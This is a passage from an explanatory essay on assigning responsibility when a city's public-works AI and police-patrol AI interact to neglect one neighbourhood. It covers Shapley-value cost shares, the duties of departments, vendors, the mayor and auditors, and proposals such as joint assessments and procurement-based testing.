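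One solution from game theory, the Shapley value, averages the number of faults each system adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. The works system adds 2 faults if counted first and 9 if counted second, so its share is 5.5. The patrol system adds 3 or 10, so its share is 6.5. These shares sum to 12 and could help the council divide the cost of repairs. They don't establish blame, because a department may have had no way of knowing that the other system would multiply the damage.

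**The departments** should answer for the scores and data they chose. Under separate incentives, this is enough to hold them responsible, because each system would have neglected H whatever the other did. Under lock-in, each department could truthfully say that its system made the best choice available given the other's behaviour, but it would still have to explain why it never checked for the interaction. Residents would probably struggle to win damages, since US courts, for example, are often reluctant to hold cities liable for how they divide police and other services.

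**The vendors** can be held responsible for defects in their products and for anything they knew and concealed. A vendor that sold only the works system may never have seen the patrol system, but one that supplied both, or trained them together, would have a much weaker excuse. The amended AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on technical access and assistance, but this covers a system's components, not another agency's system. The city would have to use its own contracts to require vendors to cooperate in joint tests.

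The mayor has the clearest responsibility for the interaction, because escaping lock-in requires both departments to change at once, and only the mayor's office can direct them to do that. Where an independent authority runs the police, there may be no single official with this power, and responsibility would fall on whoever could have arranged an agreement.

**An auditor or ombudsman** may be the first to find the harm, though neither caused it. Officials can reasonably claim ignorance until someone compares crew hours with patrol hours. If the pattern continues after an auditor reports it, identifiable people have decided to leave it in place. An ombudsman who relies on complaints would be less likely to discover the pattern, because the residents of H already under-report their problems. Some ombudsmen can start investigations themselves, which would avoid this weakness.

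### Filling the gap

In a joint assessment, the departments would study their systems together before deployment. EU environmental law provides a precedent by requiring developers of many large projects to consider how each project's effects would combine with those of existing and approved projects nearby. Public agencies appear to have no equivalent general duty for their AI systems.

Santoro proposes using procurement to enforce limits on what a system may optimise, what data it may use and when it may act alone. Legislatures would set basic rules, city leaders and agencies would adapt them to each use, and before winning a contract, vendors would have to show that their systems complied. A city could add joint testing to these conditions without waiting for a national law. It would be harder to add these conditions to a contract that another department had already signed.

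| Measure | Status | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | In law, with obligations delayed | One high-risk system |
| US, Canadian and UK federal or central government rules | In use | One system or use at a time |
| EU rights bodies' access to documents | In law | Files on one or several systems |
| UK market investigation | In use for markets | Several firms together |
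| Certification of reasoning agents | Proposed | One agent with varied counterparts |
| Procurement limits | Proposed as a general approach | One system, unless the city adds joint tests |
| Joint assessment | Exists for environmental effects; a possible extension to AI | Several systems together |
| Auditor with test access to both systems | Auditors exist; joint technical access would usually need new rules | Several systems together |

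A joint assessment could find a problem before it harmed anyone, but it would depend on simulating how residents respond. An auditor could use records from the real city, though only after the systems had begun to affect it. The auditor would also need both departments to keep comparable records, and the contracts to allow tests such as freezing one system while the other retrains.

The departments may also buy their systems years apart. The city could require the second department to test its system with the one already running, but the first department could later change its system's score or retrain it on new data. The city would therefore have to repeat the test after major changes to either system, and give one named office the authority to require it.
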